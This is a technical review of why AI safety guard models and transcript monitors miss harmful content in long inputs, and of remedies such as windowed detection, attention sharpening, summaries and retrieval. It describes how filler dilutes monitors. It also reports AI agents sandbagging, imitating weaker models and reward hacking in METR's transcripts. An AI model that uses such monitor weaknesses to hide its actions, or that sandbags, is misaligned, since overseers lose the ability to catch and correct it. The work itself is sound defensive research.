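The guards' recall fell by 51 points in the filled set and by 18 points in the repeated set, which has no filler because every word belongs to a copy of the unsafe sample. The two sets have the same number of words at each length, so dilution seems to account for about two thirds of the loss in the filled set and length for the rest.

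That split is only approximate, because repetition changes more than the proportion of unsafe text. A 100-word sample appears more than 300 times in the longest texts, including at the very beginning and end, which gives the guard more than 300 chances to detect it. These extra chances can hide how much length would reduce detection of a single passage, so 18 points probably underestimates that effect. The filler also adds harmless content, which a guard might treat as a sign that the whole text is safe, even if its attention to the sample stayed the same.

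Recall was also higher when the sample was at the beginning or end of the prompt than when it was in between, by 7 points for 256-word prompts and 31 points for 16,000-word prompts.

The decline occurs with other kinds of filler as well as encyclopaedia articles. When Chen and colleagues tested six of the guards with other filler, recall fell from 69% to 27% in real conversations, from 84% to 49% in computer code and from 72% to 39% in Chinese Wikipedia text. In the main experiment, filler on the same subject as the sample did 2 to 4 points less harm than random filler. They suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the risk.

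### How widely the guards differ

The table gives results, in per cent, for seven guards on the filled set. An answer is unreadable if it doesn't follow the guard's output format. Chen and colleagues count it as an error, so it is a miss on an unsafe text and a false alarm on a safe one.

| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 1,000 | Recall, 4,000 | Recall, 16,000 | Recall, 32,000 | False alarms, 256 | False alarms, 32,000 | Unreadable, 32,000 |
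|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 43.1 | 39.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 15.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
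| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 6.5 |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 15 points over the whole range, while WildGuard lost nearly all of its 86 points. Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every guard. NemotronGuard V2 was lowest at 4,000 words and then recovered 8 points, and two other guards recovered slightly between 16,000 and 32,000 words.

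Some of these losses have little to do with dilution. At 32,000 words, WildGuard gave no readable verdict in 40% of cases, and these cases also account for most of its false alarms. ShieldGemma classified every text of 16,000 words or more as safe, but its base model, Gemma 2, has a context window of only 8,192 tokens.

### From attention to the verdict

To find out where the information gets lost, Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the last token of the input, where the verdict forms, gives to the unsafe sample in six guards. Averaged over all heads and layers, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest texts to the longest. The sample's share of the words falls by a factor of 128 over the same range, so attention to it fell far less than it would have if attention were spread evenly over all tokens.

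They then measured the margin, which is the guard's output score for the word "unsafe" minus its score for "safe" (or whatever words it uses). The guard answers "unsafe" when the margin is positive. In all six guards, the margins on unsafe texts shrank as the filler got longer, and in several guards, many of the margins became negative.

A lower threshold for long texts would solve the problem only if filler lowered all margins equally. The table allows a rough check for Llama Guard 3, whose false alarms fell along with its recall. If its scores for safe and unsafe texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that brought its false alarms at 32,000 words back up to 7.9% would raise its recall from 14.5% to about 36%, still far below the 66% it reaches on short texts. So filler makes this guard both more lenient and worse at telling safe texts from unsafe ones.

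The margins showed no systematic decline in the repeated set, which has no filler to draw attention away. Chen and colleagues add that recall didn't drop there either. This conflicts with their average drop of 18 points, unless that drop came mainly from guards outside these six.

They also tested whether attention, margin and recall move together for reasons other than length, using 48 data points from six guards at eight lengths. After they removed the variation explained by length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. If attention affected recall only through the margin, the last correlation should be about 0.65 × 0.83 = 0.54, which is very close to the observed 0.56.

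These correlations are weak evidence of cause and effect, and Chen and colleagues say they don't establish strict causality. The link between margin and recall holds almost by definition, because the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The analysis controls for length but not for the guard, so some of the correlation may only reflect that better guards attend more to the unsafe sample and have larger margins.

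### Retrieval heads

Attention to the unsafe sample is concentrated in a few heads. To find them, Chen and colleagues compared how much attention a head gives to each token of the sample and to each token of the filler:

$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{sample}} / n_{\text{sample}}}{A_{\text{filler}} / n_{\text{filler}}}$$

Here $A$ is the total attention that a part of the text receives and $n$ is its number of tokens. A head that does not distinguish sample from filler has a $\sigma$ of about 1. They ranked the heads by $\sigma$ at every length, averaged the ranks, and called the top 5% "retrieval heads". Most of these lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. The 5% of heads that attend most to the sample account for 28% to 52% of the attention it receives, depending on the guard.

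Training a language model to be a guard seems to strengthen such heads more than it creates new ones. The ranking of all heads by attention to the sample was similar in each guard and the model it came from (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96). But at 32,000 words, the top 5% of heads held a share of that attention 8 to 20 percentage points larger in the guard. It is less certain that these are largely the same heads, because the paper also reports a Jaccard index of only 0.09 to 0.47, apparently for the overlap between the two groups of top heads (1 would mean the groups were identical).

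### Which interventions support a causal reading

Chen and colleagues also changed what the six guards could attend to, using unsafe texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words. With the whole text visible, the guards flagged 47.8%. When a mask hid the filler and left only the unsafe sample and the guard's own instructions, they flagged 70.2%. When the mask left an equal amount of random filler instead, they flagged 24.0%. (The 47.8% is itself a puzzle, because the main results for the same guards and lengths imply around 40%. The experiment may have read the verdict directly from the margin, which would avoid unreadable answers.)

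The gain from hiding the filler is good evidence that filler causes misses. It doesn't show how, because the mask removes both the competition for attention and the harmless content that might make a guard more lenient. The comparison with random filler also removes the only unsafe passage, so recall had to fall. It is therefore weak evidence that shortening the text isn't what helps, though Chen and colleagues treat it as proof. If anything, recall of 24% is high for texts with no unsafe sample in view.

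Amplifying the retrieval heads is a better test of attention itself, because the text stays the same. In these heads, they multiplied the last token's attention to the unsafe sample by a factor $\alpha$ and rescaled the weights so that they again summed to one. A weight of $a$ then becomes

$$\frac{\alpha a}{1 + (\alpha - 1)\,a}$$

Changing the heads that read the sample raised recall by 1.5 points with $\alpha = 2$, 3.8 with $\alpha = 4$ and 6.4 with $\alpha = 8$. The same change in an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This supports a causal role for attention, because the gain grew with $\alpha$ and did not appear in the random heads.

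But the effect is small. In Llama Guard 3, the top 5% of heads give the sample 9.4% of their attention at 32,000 words, which $\alpha = 8$ raises to about 45%. That increase should more than offset a three- to fivefold loss, but it recovers less than a third of what hiding the filler does. Some of the remaining damage may come from heads the experiment didn't change, or from earlier layers, where filler can change the token vectors before the last token attends to them. Gollapudi and colleagues found signs of this in their retrieval model, where irrelevant documents seemed to spoil the query vector. Leniency towards texts that are mostly harmless could explain the rest.

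### Splitting the input and sharpening attention

Both remedies that Chen and colleagues propose work without further training. Chunked detection cuts the text into consecutive windows of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, runs the guard on each, and flags the text if the guard labels any window unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model, uses the same rule with overlapping windows.

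Attention-head sharpening keeps the text whole and divides the scores in the retrieval heads by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before softmax. Setting $\tau = 0.5$ would double the lead of a token that scores 5 above 10,000 tied competitors, raising its weight from 1.5% to 69%. Unlike SSMax, this method uses the same factor at every length and changes only the chosen heads. The experiments covered the top 1%, 5% and 10% of heads, with temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7. The method needs labelled samples only to find the heads. It also needs access to the guard's internals, whereas chunked detection works with a guard that can only be queried.

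The table gives averages, in per cent, for six guards on the filled set. The sharpening column uses the top 10% of heads and $\tau = 0.5$, the best setting at most lengths.

| Words | F1, no remedy | F1, sharpening | F1, 128-word windows | F1, 512-word windows | False alarms, 128-word windows | False alarms, 512-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 17.8 | 14.2 |
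| 1,000 | 73.8 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 4,000 | 59.8 | 74.2 | 79.8 | 78.2 | 35.2 | 22.2 |
| 16,000 | 49.2 | 65.4 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 48.9 | 29.7 |
| 32,000 | 40.2 | 56.2 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 57.7 | 34.9 |

At 32,000 words, splitting recovers most of the loss and sharpening recovers a little over a third. However, F1 is a lenient measure here because 58% of the texts are unsafe. A guard that flagged every text would score 73%, only about four points less than chunked detection on the longest texts. The two window sizes have nearly equal F1 scores at 32,000 words, but their errors differ. The reported figures imply that the 128-word windows catch roughly 90% of unsafe texts and flag 58% of safe ones, while the 512-word windows catch about 79% and flag 35%. Without splitting, the guards catch 29% of unsafe texts and flag 16% of safe ones.

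The false alarms grow with length even though Chen and colleagues had removed all Wikipedia filler that any guard in a panel marked unsafe. Windows of ordinary text might therefore trigger more false alarms. But some of the safe samples come from benchmarks of harmless questions that contain alarming words, so the rates on everyday conversations could well be lower.

In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern with Llama Prompt Guard 2, which can read only 512 tokens at a time. They scored longer texts in overlapping windows and used the highest score. On public collections of attack prompts, the guard caught 77% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 17%. On records of AI agents' work, which run to 32,000 tokens, it caught 75% with a false-alarm rate of 71%. The records differ from the prompts in content as well as length, so the windows may not be the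 only reason for the increase in false alarms.

A fixed threshold can be the main problem. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a detector on e-mail text with and without planted instructions. The detector uses the highest window score as the document's score. On 2,000-word documents, it still ranked almost every tampered document above the clean ones (AUROC 0.998), but it flagged every clean document at the threshold that had worked for 20-word documents. The guards in LongGuard give each window a yes or no, so chunked detection can't adjust its threshold unless it uses the guards' margins instead of those answers.

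### Choosing the settings by length

No single setting was best in every case, so Chen and colleagues built a lookup table for each guard. It lists the setting with the best F1 score for each of eight lengths, separately for prompts and answers, and doing nothing is one of the options. The guard first reads the whole text as usual. If it classifies the text as unsafe, the system keeps that verdict. Otherwise, the system applies the setting from the table and uses the new verdict.

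The tests of this system used held-out samples from the filled set and four other collections, two of long attack prompts and two of long model answers. Across these five sets, chunked detection raised the average score of the six guards by 21.8 points and sharpening raised it by 12.6. The lookup table contributed little to these gains. Chunked detection with one fixed window size for each guard raised the average by 20.4 points.

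The gains behind these averages vary widely between guards. Chunked detection added 40 points for each of the two NemotronGuard models and 26 for Llama Guard 3, but only 1.8 for Qwen3Guard and nothing for PolyGuard. YuFeng-XGuard gained 23 points, of which 18 came from a single collection of attack prompts where 88% of its original answers were unreadable. Splitting the text let it answer in the right format, which is useful but doesn't fix dilution. The two attack collections contain no safe texts, so a system can't lose points on them by flagging too much.

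On the held-out samples, false alarms rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunked detection and to 21.9% with sharpening. On the two collections of model answers, false alarms sometimes fell, for example from 24.9% to 15.8% with sharpening. A system that keeps every "unsafe" verdict can't correct a false alarm, so these drops probably occurred because the guard model's first reading produced unreadable answers, which count as false alarms on safe texts, and the second reading replaced them.

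At 32,000 words, the system with chunked detection processes 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading, presumably because the guard reads the text twice and rereads its instructions for every window. With sharpening, the figure is 1.8 times.

### Other evidence on added context

The best independent study, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), points to a somewhat different cause. It tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards. The researchers added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions, as a search-based assistant would. This changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% for the steadiest guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. In 72% of these changes, a correct verdict became wrong.

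Most of the effect came from the first passage, and adding nine more usually changed few further verdicts. Attention dilution would cause a steadier decline. A guard's own instructions typically take up several hundred tokens, so one passage of about 200 tokens dilutes attention only modestly, and ten dilute it much more. Llama Guard 4 fits dilution better, since it was the most sensitive to the number of passages.

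She and her colleagues propose that harmless text biases guards towards "safe". In support of this, they found that adding Wikipedia passages to 1,569 harmless questions that guards tend to flag by mistake changed the verdict in about 14% of cases, and two thirds of the changes were corrections. A guard that had just become less reliable would have made more mistakes on these questions too. The drop in false alarms for several guards in LongGuard's results also fits this explanation.

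Two simple countermeasures did not help much. Giving GPT-oss-120B more time to reason reduced the rate of changed verdicts by 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 points for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced changed verdicts in most of them, but in four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors when judging questions.

The two studies may disagree because they cover different ranges of input length. Ten passages come to a few thousand words at most, and the prompts have a standard format that separates the question from the passages. LongGuard's texts are up to 32,000 words long, and nothing marks where the sample begins. A bias towards "safe" could cause many of the losses in shorter texts, and dilution could become the main cause as the text grows, but no one has yet measured both effects in one experiment.

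Results for agents are worse but harder to interpret. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that existing guards classified 39% of long computer-use records correctly, compared with 82% for guards trained on such records. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that general language models did much better than specialised guards on agent records, and suggests that the guards did worse because they were trained mostly on single prompts and short dialogues. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading defences against planted instructions often fail in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. All three papers compare long inputs with short ones that also differ in content or format, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliarity.

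*The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied only session length, from 2 to 64 turns. Two of its seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

### Training guards on long inputs

Kasundra and colleagues trained a guard model, AprielGuard, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 282 long documents and conversations, about half of which had harmful material planted at various depths. It found 96% of the unsafe texts with 1% false alarms. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it found only 78%, whereas on public benchmarks reasoning lowered its score by just two points. The results are encouraging, but they come from the developers' own small test, which they did not run on other guards or on a version of AprielGuard trained on short texts.

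*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) makes a comparison of that kind for a smaller text classifier. It reports that training on long texts raised accuracy by 27.6 points when the relevant passage lay within the part the model could read, and by 0.1 points when it lay outside. The effect depended on the filler text. Accuracy rose by 19 points with boilerplate and 13 with encyclopaedic text, but fell by 2 points with passages from other classification tasks, which resemble the relevant passage.

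Guards that need no training can also benefit from long examples. kNNGuard compares a language model's activations on a new input with those on a stored set of labelled examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) found that using a separate set of long examples substantially improved its verdicts on medium and long inputs, with no loss on short ones. Some of the original weakness must therefore have come from comparing long texts with short examples, a mismatch that neither splitting nor sharpening addresses directly.

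The classifier's result with similar-looking filler may matter most for the programmer's transcript. A guard trained to ignore articles and boilerplate could still miss one deletion among the transcript's routine file operations.

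## Splitting a transcript into windows

If a monitor reads 20 turns at a time, at most 19 ordinary turns can dilute the important one, however long the conversation is. This removes most of the dilution, and Chen and colleagues found that it recovered most of the detection that guard models lose on long inputs. But the model that judges turn 600 can't use anything outside its window. In the rolling-window probes, by contrast, the language model reads the whole transcript and the windows only group its scores.

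### The procedure and its reading cost

The designer first chooses a window length and an overlap, which is the number of turns that neighbouring windows share. The monitor scores each window separately, using the same instructions. A rule, usually the maximum, combines the window scores into one score for the transcript. A person or a stronger model then rereads any window that scores above a threshold, along with some of the text around it.

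A transcript of $N$ turns, with windows of $w$ turns and an overlap of $o$ turns, needs

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{N - o}{w - o} \right\rceil$$

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies this to the 1,000-turn transcript, with windows of 20 turns and 500 tokens of instructions per reading.

| Way of reading | Readings | Tokens read | Token pairs per attention layer | Longest passage that always fits in one window |
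|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 1 | 100,500 | 5,050 million | any |
| Windows, no overlap | 50 | 125,000 | 156 million | 1 turn |
| Windows, overlap of 5 turns | 67 | 166,500 | 207 million | 6 turns |
| Windows, overlap of 10 turns | 99 | 247,500 | 309 million | 11 turns |

Language model providers usually charge by the token. Under that pricing, windows without overlap cost about a quarter more than reading the whole transcript once, and windows that overlap by half cost about two and a half times as much. Someone who runs their own monitor may instead save computation, because attention compares each token with every earlier one in the same input, and splitting the transcript into windows reduces these comparisons by at least 94%.

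A passage always fits into at least one window if it is at most one turn longer than the overlap. With 20-turn windows and no overlap, a boundary splits one in ten three-turn passages. For example, a request in turn 598 and the deletion in turn 600 are both in the window from turn 581 to turn 600, but if both came one turn later, the boundary would separate them. An overlap of two turns would keep them together in one window.

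### False alarms across 50 windows

If each harmless window has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the windows err independently, the false-alarm formula for a maximum gives

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

so the monitor flags about 39% of harmless transcripts. For the 99 half-overlapping windows it gives 63%, but neighbouring windows share half their text, so the real rate would be lower.

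Errors also tend to cluster by subject. Suppose a tenth of harmless transcripts are about network security and each of their windows has a 10% chance of a false alarm, while the other transcripts never cause one. The average rate per window is still 1%, but the monitor now flags only about 10% of harmless transcripts, including nearly all those about network security. The false alarms therefore fall almost entirely on one group of users.

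A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more harmful windows. With 50 independent windows, keeping the transcript's false-alarm rate at 1% requires a rate of 0.02% per window. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and a harmful window scores three standard deviations higher on average, tightening the per-window rate from 1% to 0.02% lowers the chance of catching that window from 75% to about 30%. The designer can set the threshold by scoring many long harmless transcripts, taking the maximum for each, and choosing the value that 1% of these maxima exceed. This accounts for correlated errors without a formula, but the designer has to repeat it for other transcript lengths.

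Another way to limit false alarms is to have a stronger model reread each flagged window with 100 turns of context. At a false-flag rate of 1% per window, a harmless transcript has half a false flag on average, so rereading adds about 5,000 tokens per transcript. If the stronger model clears 95% of the false flags, independently of one another, the share of harmless transcripts flagged drops from 39% to about 2.5%. But rereading can't recover a harmful window that the first monitor scored too low to flag.

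### A test on METR's transcripts

METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. In some, METR had instructed the model to sandbag, or perform worse than it can. Others show unwanted behaviour that arose without instructions.

A 30-hour project in 2026 used 553 of these transcripts, each up to 150,000 tokens long, to compare reading in windows with reading the whole transcript. 293 were harmless, and the rest showed some form of sandbagging. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts a million tokens, scored each input from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 counted as a detection. It read each transcript once as a whole and once in windows of 20 messages. For the windowed reading, the highest window score became the transcript's score.

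Of the cases that the whole-transcript reading had missed, the windows caught about 93% of those in which a model deliberately left a task partly unsolved, 86% of those in which it imitated a weaker model, and 45% of those in which it refused a task. The gain was marginal for outright sabotage. Neither method caught anything in two other categories, which comprised 53 transcripts of models reasoning about what kind of task they had and 17 of models giving up early.

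The windowed monitor's only errors were misses, so it raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts. With ten independent windows per transcript and a 1% false-alarm rate per window, the formula gives about 28 false alarms. The true rate per window was therefore probably much lower in this test, although these short transcripts are weak evidence of the rate on longer ones.

The two failures probably have little to do with length. In one of METR's examples of giving up, the model wrote that it kept running out of computing time. It had used only half its tokens, and other models and people had shown the task was feasible. Without those facts, the transcript reads like an honest failure. Both methods scored these categories close to 0, so a lower threshold would hardly have helped.

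The gains in the other categories are good evidence that splitting can help, but weaker evidence that dilution was the problem. The windows did better on short transcripts as well as long ones. Performance had no clear link with length, except on refusals, where both methods did better on longer transcripts. The gains could also come from ten windows giving the monitor ten chances to exceed 50 instead of one. Scoring the whole transcript ten times and keeping the highest score would test this, but the project didn't include that comparison.

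The project also used a single weak monitor with one threshold and one window length. In METR's own tests on whole transcripts, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of reward hacking (cheating on a task) and sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate. Almost all the sandbagging was prompted, and METR warns that prompted examples are often obvious. One model, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to appear weaker and should make some errors, and a window containing such a sentence is easy to judge.

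Frontier models used as monitors also miss more in very long transcripts than in short ones. The tests in *The Oversight Gap* showed that length affects some models more than others.

### Evidence in two different windows

Suppose a company allows its AI assistant to export customer records only after a manager approves the export. In one transcript, the manager approves it in turn 200 and the assistant exports the records in turn 600. A second transcript is identical except that turn 200 is an ordinary remark, so the export is forbidden. A monitor that reads only the window from turn 581 to turn 600 can't distinguish the two exports, because that window is the same in both transcripts.

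The other window doesn't help either if the monitor scores it for harm. Approving an export and making an ordinary remark are both harmless. If both get a score of 0.01, the two transcripts produce the same list of 50 scores, and any rule for combining the scores gives the same result for both. A designer could give approvals a negative score to offset the export's score, but then an approval of a different export would offset it too.

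*The Oversight Gap* gives a general limit. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of what a monitor reads in permitted cases and $P_1$ the distribution in forbidden ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of permitted cases it approves and the share of forbidden cases it blocks. If $A$ is the set of inputs it approves, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

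The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. When the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and no monitor can exceed 50% balanced accuracy. If the export turn mentioned an approval in 90% of permitted cases and 30% of forbidden ones, and nothing else differed, TV would be 0.6 and the best possible balanced accuracy would be 80%.

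The paper tested ways past this limit using conversations in which an assistant told a customer a personal detail, such as an address, that belonged either to that customer or to someone else. Nine language models averaged 50.5% from the conversation alone, and 50.4% when instructed to imagine a second run of the conversation for comparison. Six of the models averaged 68.2% when they also received the customer's true record, and reached 100% when they were also given an explicit rule for comparing the two values. For the export, the corresponding remedy is to give the monitor the approval record and tell it to check that the approval came before the export and covers the same data.

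Evidence that adds up across windows is easier to recover because it still raises the mean of the window scores. The approval is harder to recover because it changes the meaning of a turn in another window.

### Overlap and window length

Overlap helps only when the related turns are close together. The windows would have to overlap by at least 400 turns to guarantee that the approval and the export appear in the same one. With windows of 800 turns, the monitor would read turns 1 to 800 and then 401 to 1,000. Each window would cover most of the transcript, so most of the dilution would return.

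The best window length also depends on what the monitor looks for. *Murmur* (2026), on transcribing long recordings, recommends windows of a few minutes. Windows of 30 seconds lose the context needed to identify speakers, but a single pass over the whole recording can get stuck in a repetition loop and lose all of it. Windows can be shorter if only the words matter, because word accuracy stops improving at a shorter window length than speaker identification does. The same may be true of monitoring. A monitor needs only a few turns to recognise a command that deletes a log, but it can need many more to judge whether someone authorised it.

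Many systems use overlap, but few studies measure its effect. In *Don't Scroll Back*, for example, Min and Song (2026) searched old dialogue in 128-token passages with a 32-token overlap, but didn't test the same passages without overlap. The case for overlap therefore rests mainly on the geometry in the first table.

### Running and hierarchical summaries

Each window can come with a summary of everything before it instead of more text. This summary changes after every window, so a detail can be lost at any update. If the approval has a 95% chance of surviving each update, it has a $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, chance of surviving the 20 updates between turn 200 and turn 600. Even at 98% per update, the chance is only 67%.

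A hierarchical summary takes fewer steps than a running update. The model could summarise 50 windows separately, combine those summaries in groups of ten, and then combine the five results. If the approval had a 95% chance of surviving each step, it would have an 86% chance of surviving all three. But each step discards much more text, so the chance of survival per step may be lower.

Min and Song measured the loss on work conversations and casual chats with up to 160,000 tokens of history. They took windows of 1,024 tokens and identified gaps, where a reader couldn't understand a statement without earlier turns. Each method could keep 1,024 tokens of material from the history, except for a comparison that kept all of it. The table shows the percentage of gaps for which the kept material contained the missing information. A missing link is an earlier reason, cause or logical connection, so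 it is the closest match to the approval.

| Material kept from the history | All gaps | Who or what is meant | Missing property or state | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84 | 79 | 84 | 74 |
| Most recent turns | 41 | 51 | 39 | 34 |
| Running summary | 36 | 42 | 36 | 25 |
| Hierarchical summary | 32 | 33 | 36 | 16 |
| Keyword search | 51 | 60 | 48 | 46 |
| Embedding search | 49 | 59 | 45 | 42 |
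| Both searches | 54 | 64 | 51 | 46 |
| Search for missing information | 70 | 75 | 66 | 77 |

(The first figure for the full history is higher than the figures for all three kinds of gap, perhaps because the overall score averages over windows and the others over gaps.)

Both kinds of summary kept less of the needed evidence than the last 1,024 tokens of unedited conversation. They did worst on missing links, where the hierarchical summary kept only 16%. One likely reason is that a model has to write the summary without access to the later turns that determine which details are needed. For example, an approval in turn 200 may look routine until an export in turn 600 depends on it.

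The figures are more useful for comparing methods than as exact rates, because language models both identified the gaps and judged whether the kept material filled them. The full history contains all the evidence by definition, so its missing 16% must come from truncated text or from errors by the judging model.

Summaries can also fail in ordinary agent work. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a run in which the final summary given to a coding agent to continue its work contained none of the ten facts it needed. The agent still got all ten right because a separate memory system supplied them. This is only one run, but it shows that a correct final result doesn't prove the summary was good.

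*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs AI agents, warns that free-form summaries drop constraints. One alternative it lists is a summary with fixed headings, under which the model quotes constraints word for word. This preserves the constraints, but the rest is still paraphrased. A monitor could quote approvals, refusals and access limits in the same way, with their turn numbers. This works only for conditions the designer anticipated.

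### Summaries that point back to the original

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic has used hierarchical summaries to monitor a version of Claude that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A model first compresses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. Another step combines hundreds of these summaries, typically from one user, into a report on what the user is doing.

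Examining many interactions together can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. For example, a request to click a button on a website might be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers, and the pattern across many requests can help show which. The model is also instructed to flag clearly harmful uses that nobody had listed, which a classifier trained on fixed categories may miss.

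Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These rates are much higher than Min and Song's results would suggest, but the tasks differ. Anthropic's summariser has instructions about which harms to look for, and the raters accepted summaries with minor omissions. Min and Song tested whether a summary contained one particular detail that a later passage needed.

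Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the second-level reports is harder to measure. These reports cite representative interactions, and reviewers read those and a random sample of others before they decide. The citations let reviewers catch a false accusation. The random sample may reveal something the report left out, but only for users whose report already looked suspicious.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, RCTA, on 1,140 failed runs of AI agents, which averaged 156 steps. The task was to find the earliest step that introduced the error behind the failure. RCTA uses summaries of segments to select suspicious steps, then retrieves the original text of those steps and earlier instructions from one agent to another. A model then judges whether the error was already in the instruction, using the original text as evidence and the summaries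 as context.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the right step. ECHO organises the context in a hierarchy and takes a vote among several analyses. FALAT traces how decisions, messages and tool outputs depend on one another.

| Method | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| Step by step | 5.3 | 16.9 |
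| Repeated halving | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 24.7 |
| FALAT | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| RCTA | 24.1 | 37.4 |

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines step-by-step reading as giving the model the log up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on until it reports an error. On a 1,000-turn transcript, this could mean reading 50 million tokens unless the software reuses earlier computations. The method also stops at the first false alarm, and if each step has a 1% chance of one, only 37% of runs would get through 100 steps without one. Repeatedly halving the log takes far fewer readings, but after one wrong choice the search never returns to the half containing the error. If each choice is 80% reliable, seven in a row are all correct only 21% of the time.

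RCTA's advantage fits the idea that a summary works better as an index than as a replacement for the text. The scores are low partly because the question is hard. Two human annotators chose exactly the same step in only 40% of comparisons. The task also assumes that something went wrong, whereas a monitor has to decide whether anything did.

### Searching for the missing turn

Retrieval keeps the original transcript and looks up earlier turns when a window needs them. An ordinary search uses the window as the query, so for the export it would tend to find other passages about exporting records. It could miss the approval, which might just be "yes, go ahead" and share no words with the window.

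The search for missing information in Min and Song's table works differently. A small language model looks for statements in the window that depend on something earlier, and writes a query for each that describes what is missing. A keyword search and an embedding search then rank passages from the history, and the method adds up

$$\frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{embedding}}}$$

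where the two values of $r$ are the passage's ranks. A passage that comes fifth in both searches scores 0.031, ahead of one that comes first in one and thirtieth in the other, with 0.028. The method finally extracts the most relevant turns from the best passages and shares the available space among the queries.

Most of the benefit comes from the queries. In a separate comparison, the method found 70% of the needed evidence. Searching with the whole window instead of the queries reduced this to 60%, and keeping whole passages instead of single turns reduced it to 66%. The method took about four seconds per window, compared with under one second for ordinary search. A monitor could limit the added time by searching only when a window contains an action that needs permission.

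If a search finds no approval, the approval may not exist or the search may have missed it. If the 77% for missing links also held for approvals, a monitor that flagged every export without a retrieved approval would flag 23% of the permitted ones. Even a retrieved approval may not permit the export, since it might cover different records or a later turn might withdraw it. If the company keeps approvals in a database, checking it would be more reliable than searching the conversation.

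A model may also fail to use evidence that the search has found. Min and Song gave the retrieved material to three small language models and had them summarise the current window. For histories above 64,000 tokens, the summaries included 47% of the answers that the search had found. When the models received the full history instead, their summaries included only 24% of the answers available to them.

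### A second reading of the whole transcript

A second reading of the whole transcript can connect distant turns, but it may repeat the mistakes of the first. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of continuing after a model's first verdict on why an AI agent failed. The model could open and read parts of the log. In one version, the researchers asked it three more times to reconsider its answer. In the other, which they call Continual Search, they asked it to challenge the answer and look for evidence it hadn't yet examined.

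On 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 initially had an F1 score of 0.471. Reconsidering raised it to 0.479, and searching for new evidence raised it to 0.608. But for GPT-5.5, both methods raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so explicit instructions to search may not always be necessary. With only 50 runs, these differences depend on a small number of cases.

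A second benchmark, TRAIL, has 148 logs with a median length of 100,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 had read about 20,000 tokens of distinct evidence by the time it gave its first answer. Continual Search raised this to 24,000 and reconsideration to 21,000. The model therefore judged a typical log after reading at most about a quarter of it. Windows avoid this problem because the monitor reads every part of the transcript.

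A majority vote over four independent readings did worse on TRAIL than a single reading, probably because the readings tended to miss the same evidence.

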